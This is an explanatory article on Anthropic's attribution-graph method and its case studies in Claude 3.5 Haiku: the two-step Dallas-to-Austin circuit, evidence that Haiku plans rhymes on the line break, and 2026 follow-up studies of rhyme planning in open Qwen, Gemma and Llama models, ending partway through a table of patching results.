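# Planning, arithmetic and hallucination circuits found by attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

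## What is an attribution graph, and how is one made?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs, and to describe the process in terms a person can follow. It is needed because developers do not write the steps a language model uses to answer a question. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model predicts text well, and the resulting procedures are about as opaque to the developers as to anyone else.

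On 27 March 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a method for tracing the intermediate steps of a model's computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, in case studies of how the model finds a rhyme, adds two numbers, answers the same question in several languages, or declines to answer. Both papers center on the attribution graph, a diagram that shows which parts of the model's internal activity influenced which others, and how strongly. Each graph covers a single prompt and the word or words the model is likely to produce next.

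The method developed from sparse autoencoders and single-layer transcoders. Researchers train sparse autoencoders to re-express a model's activity as a small number of active components, which are often recognisable. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used single-layer transcoders to trace how such components affect one another from layer to layer. All of the Haiku results concern one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024.

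The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" is a good example for learning the method. Haiku continues it with "Austin", at a probability of 98%. The model might get there in two steps, as a person would, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. Or it might have seen enough sentences about Dallas and Austin during training to go straight from one to the other. Both routes produce the same word, so the output alone doesn't show which one the model took.

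### Tokens, layers and superposition

A transformer, the usual type of language model, takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and special characters. It turns each token into a list of numbers (an embedding) and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each position in the text has a running total, the residual stream. Every layer takes the current total as input and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position, here the position of "is", into a score (a logit) for every possible next token, and then converts the scores into probabilities.

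Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. For each position, the model computes a set of weights, called the attention pattern, over that position and the ones before it, then adds in information from those positions in proportion to the weights. Without attention, no information about "Dallas" or "capital" could reach "is", where the model has to produce its answer. The MLP works within one position at a time and consists of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron combines the numbers at its position, switches on to some degree or stays off, and contributes to what the layer adds back to the residual stream.

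Researchers can't read a model's computation directly from its neurons, because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things rather than to one concept, such as Texas or state capitals. Such neurons are called polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model spreads each concept over many neurons because it has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. A layer with a thousand neurons can represent only a thousand concepts if each concept gets its own neuron. It can represent far more if each concept is a pattern across the whole layer, provided that only a few are present at any moment. Each neuron then takes part in many patterns, so its activity means little by itself.

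Researchers look for patterns called features. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity, found by training, that is active on few inputs and often stands for a recognisable concept.

### The cross-layer transcoder

To find features, Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs using units that are easier to interpret than neurons. These units are the features. The CLT has the same number of layers as the model.

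Each feature has an encoder, a vector that fixes what the feature responds to. Write $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ for the encoders of all the features in that layer. The activations of those features are then

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

The multiplication measures how far the residual stream points in each feature's direction. JumpReLU keeps the result if it is above a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise, so most features are off most of the time.

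Each feature also has decoders, vectors that fix what the feature adds to the model's activity when it is on. In a single-layer transcoder a feature has one decoder and contributes to the output of one MLP. In the cross-layer version it has a separate decoder for its own layer and for every later one. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ therefore adds up contributions from the features of that layer and of all earlier layers:

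$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

This makes the transcoder larger but the resulting diagrams much simpler. A concept that affects ten layers can appear as a single feature with ten decoders, whereas separate transcoders would have to represent it again in each layer.

Training minimises the sum of two quantities. One is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the true MLP output $y^{\ell}$ and the transcoder's version of it, added up over layers:

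$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2$$

The other is a penalty on using many features at once:

$$L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c \cdot \lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \rVert \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of features per layer, $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ is the concatenation of all of feature $i$'s decoders, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants the researchers choose. The tanh function rises from zero and flattens out just below one, so a clearly active feature adds roughly $\lambda$ to the penalty whether it is moderately or very active. In effect, the penalty counts active features. It includes the decoder's length because training could otherwise shrink every activation and lengthen every decoder to compensate, which would make the penalty almost zero. A higher $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

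The features often turn out to be recognisable to people, although nothing in this objective requires it. An earlier test gives some idea of how often. Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random features from a single-layer transcoder and 50 from a sparse autoencoder, both trained on a small open model, shuffled them, and tried to interpret each one without knowing its origin. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features interpretable.

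The Anthropic team trained cross-layer transcoders in several sizes, with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Haiku. The Haiku case studies use the 30-million-feature transcoder. Only about a hundred features are active at any one token.

### From the replacement model to one prompt

With a trained transcoder, the researchers can build what they call a replacement model, in which interpretable features take the place of the neurons. They run the original model as usual, including attention, but at each MLP they work out which transcoder features are active and replace the MLP's output with the sum of those features' contributions.

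The replacement model is an imperfect copy of the original. For the 18-layer model, even with the largest transcoder, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts. The test set was fairly hard, since it included only prompts that the original model got right with a confidence below 80%. Errors also build up, because a small mistake in an early layer changes the input to every later layer, and the later features then receive activity unlike anything in their training.

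To remove the mismatch for a particular prompt, the researchers run the original model on that prompt, record its activity, and use the recording to build a *local* replacement model. At every layer and token, they add back any difference between the transcoder's output and the true MLP output as a fixed correction. These corrections appear in the finished diagram as error nodes. Nobody can interpret an error node, but its size shows how much of the computation the features leave unexplained. The researchers also fix the attention patterns at their recorded values, along with the denominators of the normalisation steps, which rescale the activity between layers.

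After these changes, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. For example, it gives "Austin" a 98% probability because Haiku does. This agreement is built in, so it is no evidence that the two models reach "Austin" by the same steps. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and near it but may diverge from it farther away. They call agreement in the steps mechanistic faithfulness. It is measured by perturbing both models and checking whether they respond alike.

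### How one feature acts on another

This freezing makes effects linear, meaning that doubling a cause doubles its effect and the effects of several causes add up. Only then can a feature's activity be divided among its sources. Ordinary transformers are far from linear because neurons switch on and off, attention weights depend on the activity, and normalisation divides by a quantity that changes with the input. In the local replacement model, transcoder features stand in for the neurons, and the attention weights and denominators are constants. Whatever a feature adds to the residual stream therefore reaches later features through additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. The only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold inside each feature.

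The simplest case is that of two features at the same token, in a model with single-layer transcoders. Dunefsky and colleagues showed that the direct contribution of the earlier feature to the later one is a product of two factors:

$$z \cdot (f_{dec} \cdot f'_{enc})$$

The first factor, $z$, is the activation of the earlier feature on this prompt. The second is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder with the later feature's encoder, which is the same for every prompt. A feature for Dallas would contribute to a feature for Texas in proportion to how active it is and how well the direction it adds to the residual stream lines up with the direction the Texas feature responds to.

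Ameisen and colleagues had to extend this in two ways, because their features add to several layers and because attention carries information between tokens. For a source feature $s$ in layer $\ell_s$ and a target feature $t$ in layer $\ell_t$, the weight of the edge is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell})^T \, J_{\ell \to \ell_t} \, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

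As before, $a_s$ is the activation of the source. The sum covers every layer before the target's layer to which the source contributes. The matrix $J$ (the paper's notation also marks the two token positions) gives the rate at which a change in the residual stream at the source's position carries over to the target's position, through the residual stream itself and the frozen attention weights. $J$ excludes paths through other MLPs, because the features in those MLPs have their own nodes and edges. The edge from Dallas to Texas therefore measures only the direct effect, while indirect effects appear as paths of several edges.

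Adding up all the edges that arrive at a feature gives its activity before the threshold:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

The graph divides all of each feature's activity among named sources and error nodes. The split can be messy in practice. In one graph from *Circuit Tracing*, the 18-layer model completes an acronym for the invented "National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG". One late feature promotes that token. As expected, its strongest positive inputs come from features that promote a D in first place (0.068), an A in second place (0.065) and "DA" as the opening (0.058). Two error nodes add 0.040 and 0.036, and the largest input by magnitude is negative, −0.153 from a feature for an n at the start of a word.

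Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information moved from "Dallas" to "is" but not why the model attended to "Dallas". This omission matters more for some prompts than for others.

### From millions of edges to a diagram

A complete graph has four kinds of node. The embeddings of the prompt's tokens are at the bottom, along with the error nodes, which have no inputs. The active features at each token are in the middle. The candidate next tokens are at the top, as many as it takes to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten. By that rule, the Dallas prompt would need only one, "Austin".

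Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Dunefsky and colleagues dealt with this by working backwards from one late feature. They kept the few earlier features that contributed most to it, did the same for each of those, and merged the resulting paths. Ameisen and colleagues follow essentially the same logic to build the graph, then run a pruning algorithm that keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, whether direct or through intermediate steps. With their default settings, pruning cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and lowers the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%, but still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

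The remaining steps are manual. People label a feature by looking at the passages of text on which it is most active and the tokens it most strongly promotes. Features in early layers tend to respond to a specific word, and features in late layers tend to push the model toward a specific output and get labels such as "say Austin". Those in between are more abstract and harder to label.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes several of the features grouped under the labels in the Dallas prompt's graph. Four are most active on the exact word "capital". Another responds to phrases that mean "capital" in Turkish, Hindi and Indonesian, among other languages. A feature that is active on landmarks in central Texas is in the "say Austin" group because it mainly promotes the token "Austin" on this prompt. Several other features respond to different contexts involving the state of Texas,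 and none of them is specific to Dallas or Austin.

Features that play the same role on a prompt are grouped into a supernode, and the final diagram shows supernodes instead of individual features. For example, the various Texas features differ from one another, but here they all represent "Texas". Ameisen and colleagues want the members of a supernode to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. They group features by hand because they found no automated method that covered all the cases they needed. The grouping is a matter of judgement, and Lindsey and colleagues call their diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications".

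In the graph for the Dallas prompt, the Dallas features, with some help from features for the word "state", activate the Texas features. In parallel, the features for "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals in general. The Texas and "say a capital" groups together raise the probability of "Austin", partly directly and partly by activating the "say Austin" features. This is the two-step route a person would take. An edge also runs straight from Dallas to "say Austin", skipping Texas. Both candidate explanations, reasoning and remembered association, therefore appear in the graph and contribute to the answer.

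### Testing a graph in the original model

The graph is built from the replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about Haiku itself. Researchers test it by changing features inside Haiku, which they call intervention or steering. If the Texas features really are a step on the way to "Austin", then suppressing them or replacing them with others should change the answer in a predictable way. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and supernodes before measuring any effects, which guards against choosing the groups to fit the results.

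A cross-layer feature contributes to many layers, so adding its decoder at each one while the model runs freely risks counting the same effect more than once. *Circuit Tracing* avoids this with constrained patching. The method records the output of every MLP during a normal run, then runs the model again with a chosen layer as the cutoff. Up to that layer, each MLP's output is set to its recorded value plus a multiple of the decoders of the features under test. After that layer, the model runs on its own, so the change can affect later layers. In the paper's experiments, the attention patterns also stay at their recorded values.

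This design guarantees some of the agreement between graph and experiment, because the direct effects on other features must match the graph up to the chosen layer. Effects in later layers provide a real test of the graph, as do the words the model produces, which Lindsey and colleagues regard as the most important check.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports two kinds of test on the Dallas prompt. The first inhibited one supernode at a time by setting its features to minus two times their usual activity. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and, in turn, the "say Austin" features, but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" and "say Austin" features but barely changed the Texas features. So the two branches are separate in Haiku as well as in the diagram.

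The changed answers are consistent with this explanation. With "say a capital" inhibited, the model continued the sentence with words that are not capitals. With Dallas inhibited, it gave probabilities of 34% to Albany, 33% to Sacramento and 3% to Springfield, all capitals of American states. This is what one would expect if the model still had the instruction to name a state capital but had lost the information about which state.

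The second kind of test is more demanding, because it requires the model to produce a specific new answer. The researchers ran a matching prompt about the state containing Oakland, to which Haiku answers "Sacramento", and found a graph of the same shape, with California features in place of the Texas ones. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and switched on the California features. Haiku now answered "Sacramento" with 97% probability, although the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

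They repeated the swap with features from four other prompts. The strength in the table is the multiplier for the inserted features. In every case, they set the Texas features to minus two times their normal activity.

| City in the matching prompt | Features put in place of Texas | Strength | Most likely answer to the Dallas prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento, 97% |
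| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta, 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria, 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing, 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople, 93% |

The model could not have reached Constantinople by recalling a memorized sentence about Dallas. The later part of the circuit must look up the capital of whatever place the middle step represents, even when that place has little in common with an American state. The three cases outside the United States needed four times the intervention strength, though, and the authors suggest that the features for those places may fit less naturally into the circuit set up by the word "state".

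The exchange provides less evidence about the shortcut. The researchers left the Dallas features alone in these tests, so the direct edge from Dallas to "say Austin" should have kept pushing toward the old answer, yet the answer still changed to fit the new state. However, the researchers had also forced the Texas features well below zero, which never happens in normal use. The tests show that Haiku has a working two-step route that is strong enough to determine the answer. They weren't designed to measure how much of the original 98% came from that route and how much came from the direct association between the two cities.

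## Does Claude 3.5 Haiku choose its rhyme before it writes the line?

The Dallas prompt called for one word, and its graph covered the steps that led directly to that word. A rhyme is harder to explain because it comes at the end of a line, and the words before it have to lead up to it. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Taking the most likely token at each step, Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

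The second line has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after the first. A model could manage this in two ways. It could improvise, writing "His hunger was like a starving" without regard to the rhyme and then picking a last word that fits both the line so far and the rhyme. Or it could plan, thinking of a possible last word before starting the line and then writing the line so that this word fits at the end. Improvisation seems the natural guess, since training adjusts a language model to predict one token at a time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), written for general readers, reports that the researchers expected this too.

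The two hypotheses predict different graphs. If Haiku improvises, one path should carry the sound of "it" and another the meaning of the line, and they should meet only at "starving", the last token before the rhyme. No feature for the word "rabbit" should matter earlier. If Haiku plans, a feature for "rabbit" should be active before the line begins, with edges to the words in between as well as to the rhyme. In an intermediate case, Haiku could carry the rhyme sound forward from the first line but leave the word open until the end, and the graph would contain early features for the sound but none for the word.

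### Evidence of look-ahead before 2025

Researchers already had some evidence that neural networks represent future steps, and the clearest came from games. Lindsey and colleagues cite Jenner and colleagues, who found that a chess-playing network represents good moves later in the game and that these representations affect its current move. Other groups found that recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, learn to plan in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. Looking ahead is obviously useful in these games because a good move depends on the moves that come after it, but it is less clear why a network that predicts the next word would need to do it.

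*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) examined how much a single hidden state (the content of the residual stream at one token and one layer) reveals about later tokens in GPT-J-6B, an open language model with 28 layers. For example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". At "in", the model must be about to produce "New", and the question is whether the hidden state there also contains "York".

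The researchers' simplest method was to train a linear model to predict the later output from the one state. In another method, they copied the state at "in" into the last token of an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about", and let GPT-J continue. If it continued with "New York City", the copied state must have contained the information about the later words. This worked best when they replaced the unrelated prompt with ten trained vectors, optimised to bring out that information. Using states from the middle layers, this version predicted the token after the next one with more than 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it. Accuracy here means agreement with GPT-J's own output, and it depended heavily on GPT-J's confidence in its next token. It was 26% where that confidence was below 30%, and 95% where it was above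 90%.

This is good evidence that hidden states contain information about later tokens, but weak evidence of planning. "York" follows "New" in a fixed phrase, so a state that leads to "New" will usually reveal "York" too. The transplant also shows only that a suitable prompt can extract the information, not that GPT-J uses information about a later word to choose the words before it.

There was little evidence of planning in a stronger sense. Lindsey and colleagues say that Wu and colleagues (2024) found no evidence of planning in small models and only tentative signs that larger ones rely more on look-ahead. *What's the plan?* (2026), a later comparison of many language models, instead lists Wu and colleagues with two other 2024 papers that found implicit planning representations in specific models. It calls the Haiku study the first on implicit planning in poetry.

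Earlier research had found that models often store information on punctuation and line breaks, which turned out to be relevant to where a plan might be. Line breaks between paragraphs encode the topic well enough to predict the topics of later paragraphs, and attention heads involved in judging sentiment often read from commas.

### From "it" to the line break to "rabbit"

Lindsey and colleagues built the graph backwards from the output "rabbit", as they did for "Austin". They found an important part of the circuit on the line break after "grab it", which Haiku processes before it writes any of the second line.

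The path starts on "it", the last word of the first line. Features there activate features for words that rhyme with "eet", "it" or "et", which in turn activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break. These word features have positive edges to "say rabbit" features on the last token of the unfinished line, which raise the probability of "rabbit" as the next token. The full graph also includes other groups of features that promote earlier sounds of the candidate words, including one for words containing "ab", as in "grab".

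So the graph does not fit improvisation. It doesn't fit the halfway possibility either, because the features on the line break stand for whole words as well as for a sound. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the word features seem to be the same ones that are active when Haiku reads those words. They found no special set of features for planned words.

As with the Dallas prompt, the graph doesn't explain why Haiku attended to the line break from "starving", and the researchers still had to test the graph's findings on Haiku itself.

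### Changing the candidates

In the main tests, the researchers changed features only on the line break. In one version, the prompt included the second line up to "starving", and Haiku finished it. In the other, the prompt stopped at the line break, and Haiku wrote the whole second line 500 times for each change while the researchers recorded the last words. In most cases, they suppressed features by setting them to minus ten times their normal activity, compared with minus two times in the Dallas experiments.

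| Change made on the line break | Completion after "His hunger was like a starving" | Last word when Haiku writes the whole line |
|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6%, bandit 3% | it 30%, then gift, bit, hit and others at 1% each |
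| Suppress both, insert "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% | green 73%, sheen 3%, red 2% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme sound | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% | blabber 5%, grabber 4%, bar 3% |
| Suppress the "it" sound, insert the "ee" sound | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% | glee 14%, see 5% |

When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku finished the line with "habit" with 95% probability, even though "a starving habit" barely makes sense. The "habit" features stayed at 98% of their normal activity. "Habit" was already available as a second candidate on the line break, and Haiku used it once "rabbit" was suppressed.

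With both words suppressed, the most likely completion reached only 7%. Completions like "rat", "bandit" and "savage" are roughly what one would expect from a model that has to find an ending at the last moment. Haiku appears able to improvise when it has no planned word, although it becomes much less certain.

Suppressing the rhyme sound tests an earlier link in the graph, from sound features to word features. As that link predicts, the "rabbit" and "habit" features fell below a tenth of their normal activity. Haiku then completed the line with "jaguar" or "cobra", which could plausibly be starving but do not rhyme with "grab it". With an "ee" sound inserted instead, it chose "chimpanzee", "flea" and "monkey", which are also animals and rhyme with the new sound. The words already written still constrained the meaning, much as the improvisation hypothesis predicted, so that hypothesis seems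 to have been right on this point but incomplete.

When Haiku wrote whole lines without the "it" sound, the most common endings were "blabber", "grabber" and "bar". They echo the "ab" of "grab", and the researchers had not suppressed the features for that sound.

The "green" experiments show most clearly how a planned word affects a line. When the line was already written up to "starving", the three most likely completions all ended in "green" and together made up 41% of the probability. Two of them add a noun for the adjective to describe, as in "a starving gremlin green". When Haiku wrote the line from the beginning, the share ending in "green" rose to 73%, although the researchers inserted the feature at only five times its maximum activity, compared with fifteen times for the partly written line. This may be because the words in the middle limit how a line can end. A line that has been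 heading for "rabbit" is hard to end on "green", whereas a new line can start differently. One of the new lines was "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green".

The example couplet ends in "rabbit", but only 22% of whole lines sampled from the unmodified model did (top row of the table). "Habit" was more common, and just as many lines ended in "it", as in "he was gonna stab it". The features on the line break made both "rabbit" and "habit" available without fixing the choice, which depended on how the line began. The "it" endings are harder to attribute to those two candidates, because suppressing both left 30% of lines ending in "it". Haiku may plan those lines too, but the published graph traces only "rabbit", so it can't show such a plan.

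### Steering at every other token

The researchers then tested the same change at one token at a time. Each time, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit", added "green", and measured the probability that the line would end in "green". The change affected this probability only when they made it at the line break.

The inserted "green" feature influences Haiku's rhyme only when it is on the line break, presumably because later tokens read from that position when the model produces the rhyme. It does nothing on the token directly before the rhyme, where its path to the next word is shortest. This rules out the simple explanation that the feature just pushes the word "green" toward the output, because it would then work best on that token.

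Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, separates three claims that this experiment combines: the effect is concentrated at a single position; that position is the line break, several tokens before the rhyme; and features for the planned word are active there before the line is written. Concentration alone is not evidence of planning, because an improvising model would also show an effect at a single position, next to the rhyme, as Jacopin found in much smaller open models. The evidence for planning in Haiku is the effect's location and the features active there.

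The sweep has weaknesses. It covers one poem, as Jacopin notes, and Lindsey and colleagues give no steering strength for it, although they do for their other interventions on the couplet. Part of the outcome also follows from the design, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only on the line break. A change made at any other token leaves them in place, so "green" has to compete with both. A cleaner version would suppress both features on the line break every time and vary only the position of "green".

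### Words written toward the rhyme

A model could pick its last word early and still write the middle of the line without taking that word into account. To find out whether Haiku does this, Lindsey and colleagues built another graph, this time for "like", the fourth word of the line.

The same "rabbit" features on the line break also raise the probability of "like". They do this through a group of features that are active before comparisons, in text that is about to continue with a phrase such as "like a". The paper does not say why a comparison is useful here, but the couplet is about someone who grabs a carrot, and a simile is an easy way to get from that person to a rabbit by the end of the line.

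When the prompt was cut off at "His hunger was" and "rabbit" was suppressed on the line break, Haiku continued with "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". The comparison features dropped to zero, while the "habit" features stayed close to normal. The change began with the next word, well before the rhyme, and the new words fit the new ending.

The authors write that this process is "arguably" forward and backward planning, and call the forms they found basic. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes Haiku to produce that word, and in backward planning the same representation influences the words leading up to it.

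### Twenty-five other poems

The results above come from one couplet. For a broader test, the researchers inserted the "rabbit" or the "green" feature as the planned word in a random sample of 25 poems. Haiku ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases.

Some of the printed lines are quite good. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," Haiku originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" inserted it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Others are strained. After "There once was a bot named Claude," Haiku originally wrote "Whose responses were never flawed", and with "rabbit" inserted it wrote "Who loved to chat like a rabbit". None of the inserted words rhymes with the first line. Each overrode the rhyme scheme, and Haiku wrote the rest of the line to fit it.

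One of the lines that Lindsey and colleagues print as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare". Either they counted close synonyms or they included the line by mistake, and the 70% figure could shift somewhat depending on which is true. The conclusion would change little, because a model that ignored the line break would almost never end a poem about clouds or boxes of books on "rabbit".

The experiment shows that in most poems Haiku will use a word that someone places on the line break, but not whether Haiku normally places a word there itself in poems like these.

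### Is "planning" the right word?

Lindsey and colleagues give three main reasons for calling this planning. Haiku has more than one candidate ending active at once, so it is doing more than predicting its own future output. Pushing the model toward one candidate changes what it writes. The candidate also shapes the words before it, as well as the rhyme. This goes well beyond what Pal and colleagues found in GPT-J, where a later word could be predicted from the model's state at "in", but the experiments did not test whether that information affected the words in between.

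*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter definition, under which a model plans only if one representation helps cause both the planned word and the earlier context that makes the word fit. The "rabbit" features meet this standard for the carrot couplet. Suppressing them cuts the final "rabbit" from 81% to 2% and also removes the "like a" before it. The evidence from the 25 poems is less complete because the count covers only last words, though the printed lines suggest that the earlier words adapt too.

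Topic priming doesn't easily explain these results. The carrot in the first line could make rabbits a topic, and the features might represent only that. But priming of this kind would make an inserted word like "green" likely somewhere in the line, and 73% of the sampled lines had it at the end. A few lines do look like priming, because they contain "green" but end in "red", as in "to him it looked green and not red". Priming also doesn't easily explain why "habit", which has nothing to do with carrots, was the other candidate.

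The published experiments don't establish how Haiku distinguishes a planned word from one it has merely read. If the features on the line break are the ordinary ones for "rabbit", something else has to mark the word as the end of the coming line. This might be the position itself, or other features in the graph for "like", which include a group labelled "approaching end of rhyming line".

"Planning" also has a narrow meaning here. The plan is a possible last word for a seven-word line, and nothing in the experiments suggests that Haiku drafts several lines and compares them. *What's the plan?* makes the related point that a system can write a poem's next line well enough with limited planning, and cites earlier poetry generators that did so with fairly simple tools.

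### The other half of the poems

In a footnote, Lindsey and colleagues write that they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They say their transcoder may lack features for some planned words, or Haiku may not always plan.

The explanation about the transcoder seems plausible. Even with 30 million features, the transcoder leaves part of Haiku's activity to the error nodes, which nobody can interpret, and a plan to end on an unusual word might be there. "Rabbit" and "green" are common words and likely to have their own features. The method's general success rate also supports this explanation. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so finding plan features in half of the poems was better than usual. Failing to find a plan with this method is therefore only weak evidence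 that Haiku didn't have one.

But Haiku also seems to improvise sometimes. When both candidate rhymes were suppressed, it fell back on other endings, and about a third of the sampled lines in the carrot couplet end in "it" whether or not those candidates are available. A good rhyme also doesn't prove that the model planned it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that the open Qwen-3 models often rhyme couplets while using little planning.

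If half of the 25 poems also lacked plan features, then the 70% success rate means that some of the successes came in poems where Haiku had no visible plan of its own. Haiku would then have the mechanism for using a word on the line break even when the researchers could find no word there. This would be equally consistent with a transcoder that missed the plans and with a model that has the mechanism but doesn't always use it.

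To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a test that does not rely on the transcoder. In the poems without plan features, they could replace the entire state at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme, much as Pal and colleagues transplanted states in GPT-J, and see whether the ending changes to match the new rhyme. If it did, Haiku would have had a plan, or at least a rhyme sound, that did not show up in the features. If the ending stayed the same, the case for improvisation in those poems would be much stronger. Lindsey and colleagues report no such test, so how often Haiku plans its rhymes remains unknown, between half of the poems they examined and all of them.

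## Do other language models plan their rhymes in the same way?

Claude 3.5 Haiku and the transcoder used to study it are closed, so nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiments exactly. In 2026, four papers looked for the same rhyme planning in open models from Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families. The models range from 0.6 billion (0.6B) to 70 billion (70B) parameters.

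The Haiku result includes the claims that information about the rhyme exists before the second line begins, that it is on the line break, and that it affects both the line's ending and the words before it. These claims don't all have to be true together, and most of the open models fit only some of them.

### Steering from the last word

In *What’s the plan?*, Maar and colleagues tested 23 models of 1B to 32B with a method that needs no transcoder. They chose ten groups of rhyming words, such as those ending in "-ing" or "-ight", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write first lines for each. To switch a couplet from "-ing" to "-ight", they recorded the residual stream at one token in 85 lines of each kind and averaged it over each set. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages, slightly enlarged:

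$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{-ight}} - \bar{x}_{\text{-ing}})$$

They then added this vector at the same token of a new "-ing" line and let the model write the second line. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the vector added, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Steering on the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models. Most of them produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the correct one without steering. Only the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhymed badly even without steering, fell well short of that.

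This is weaker evidence of planning than it may seem. The last word of the first line sets the rhyme for the second, so an improvising model would also have to look back at that word, but only when it is about to write the rhyme. Steering on the last word also worked best in the lower layers, where the model's state still mostly reflects the word itself, so the change may be close to editing "wing" in the prompt. Evidence from the line break and from the words the model writes before the rhyme is more informative.

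### Is the rhyme on the line break?

Of the models that Maar and colleagues tested, only Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B showed a strong effect from steering on the line break. In those two, it worked almost as well as steering on the last word.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked whether the model's hidden state at the line break encodes the rhyme, and then whether the model uses that information. For the first question, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read one chosen property from a model's internal activity. Each probe used the hidden state at a single token and layer to predict the rhyming word the model went on to write. They trained separate probes for the last word of the first line, the line break and the first few tokens of the second line.

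On ordinary text, the probes got steadily worse at predicting words further ahead, and at eight tokens they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The rhyme comes about eight tokens after the line break on average, yet probes on the line break predicted it far better than guessing would. They also did better than probes on the next token, even though that token is closer to the rhyme.

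The advantage of the line break over the next token grew with model size. In Gemma 3, the accuracy difference rose from 0.11 at 1B to 0.38 at 27B. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, it was indistinguishable from zero up to 8B but clearly positive in the largest model of each family.

The probe results are consistent with planning at the line break in large models from all three families, but a probe shows only what a state contains. The line break may pick up the sound of the last word through attention without any later token using it. To test this, Ma and Rui used activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another. They wrote pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the state at one token from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear". The table gives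 the share of lines that took the new rhyme when they copied the state at every layer, with 100 lines for each entry.

| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 1B | 59% | 2% |
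| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

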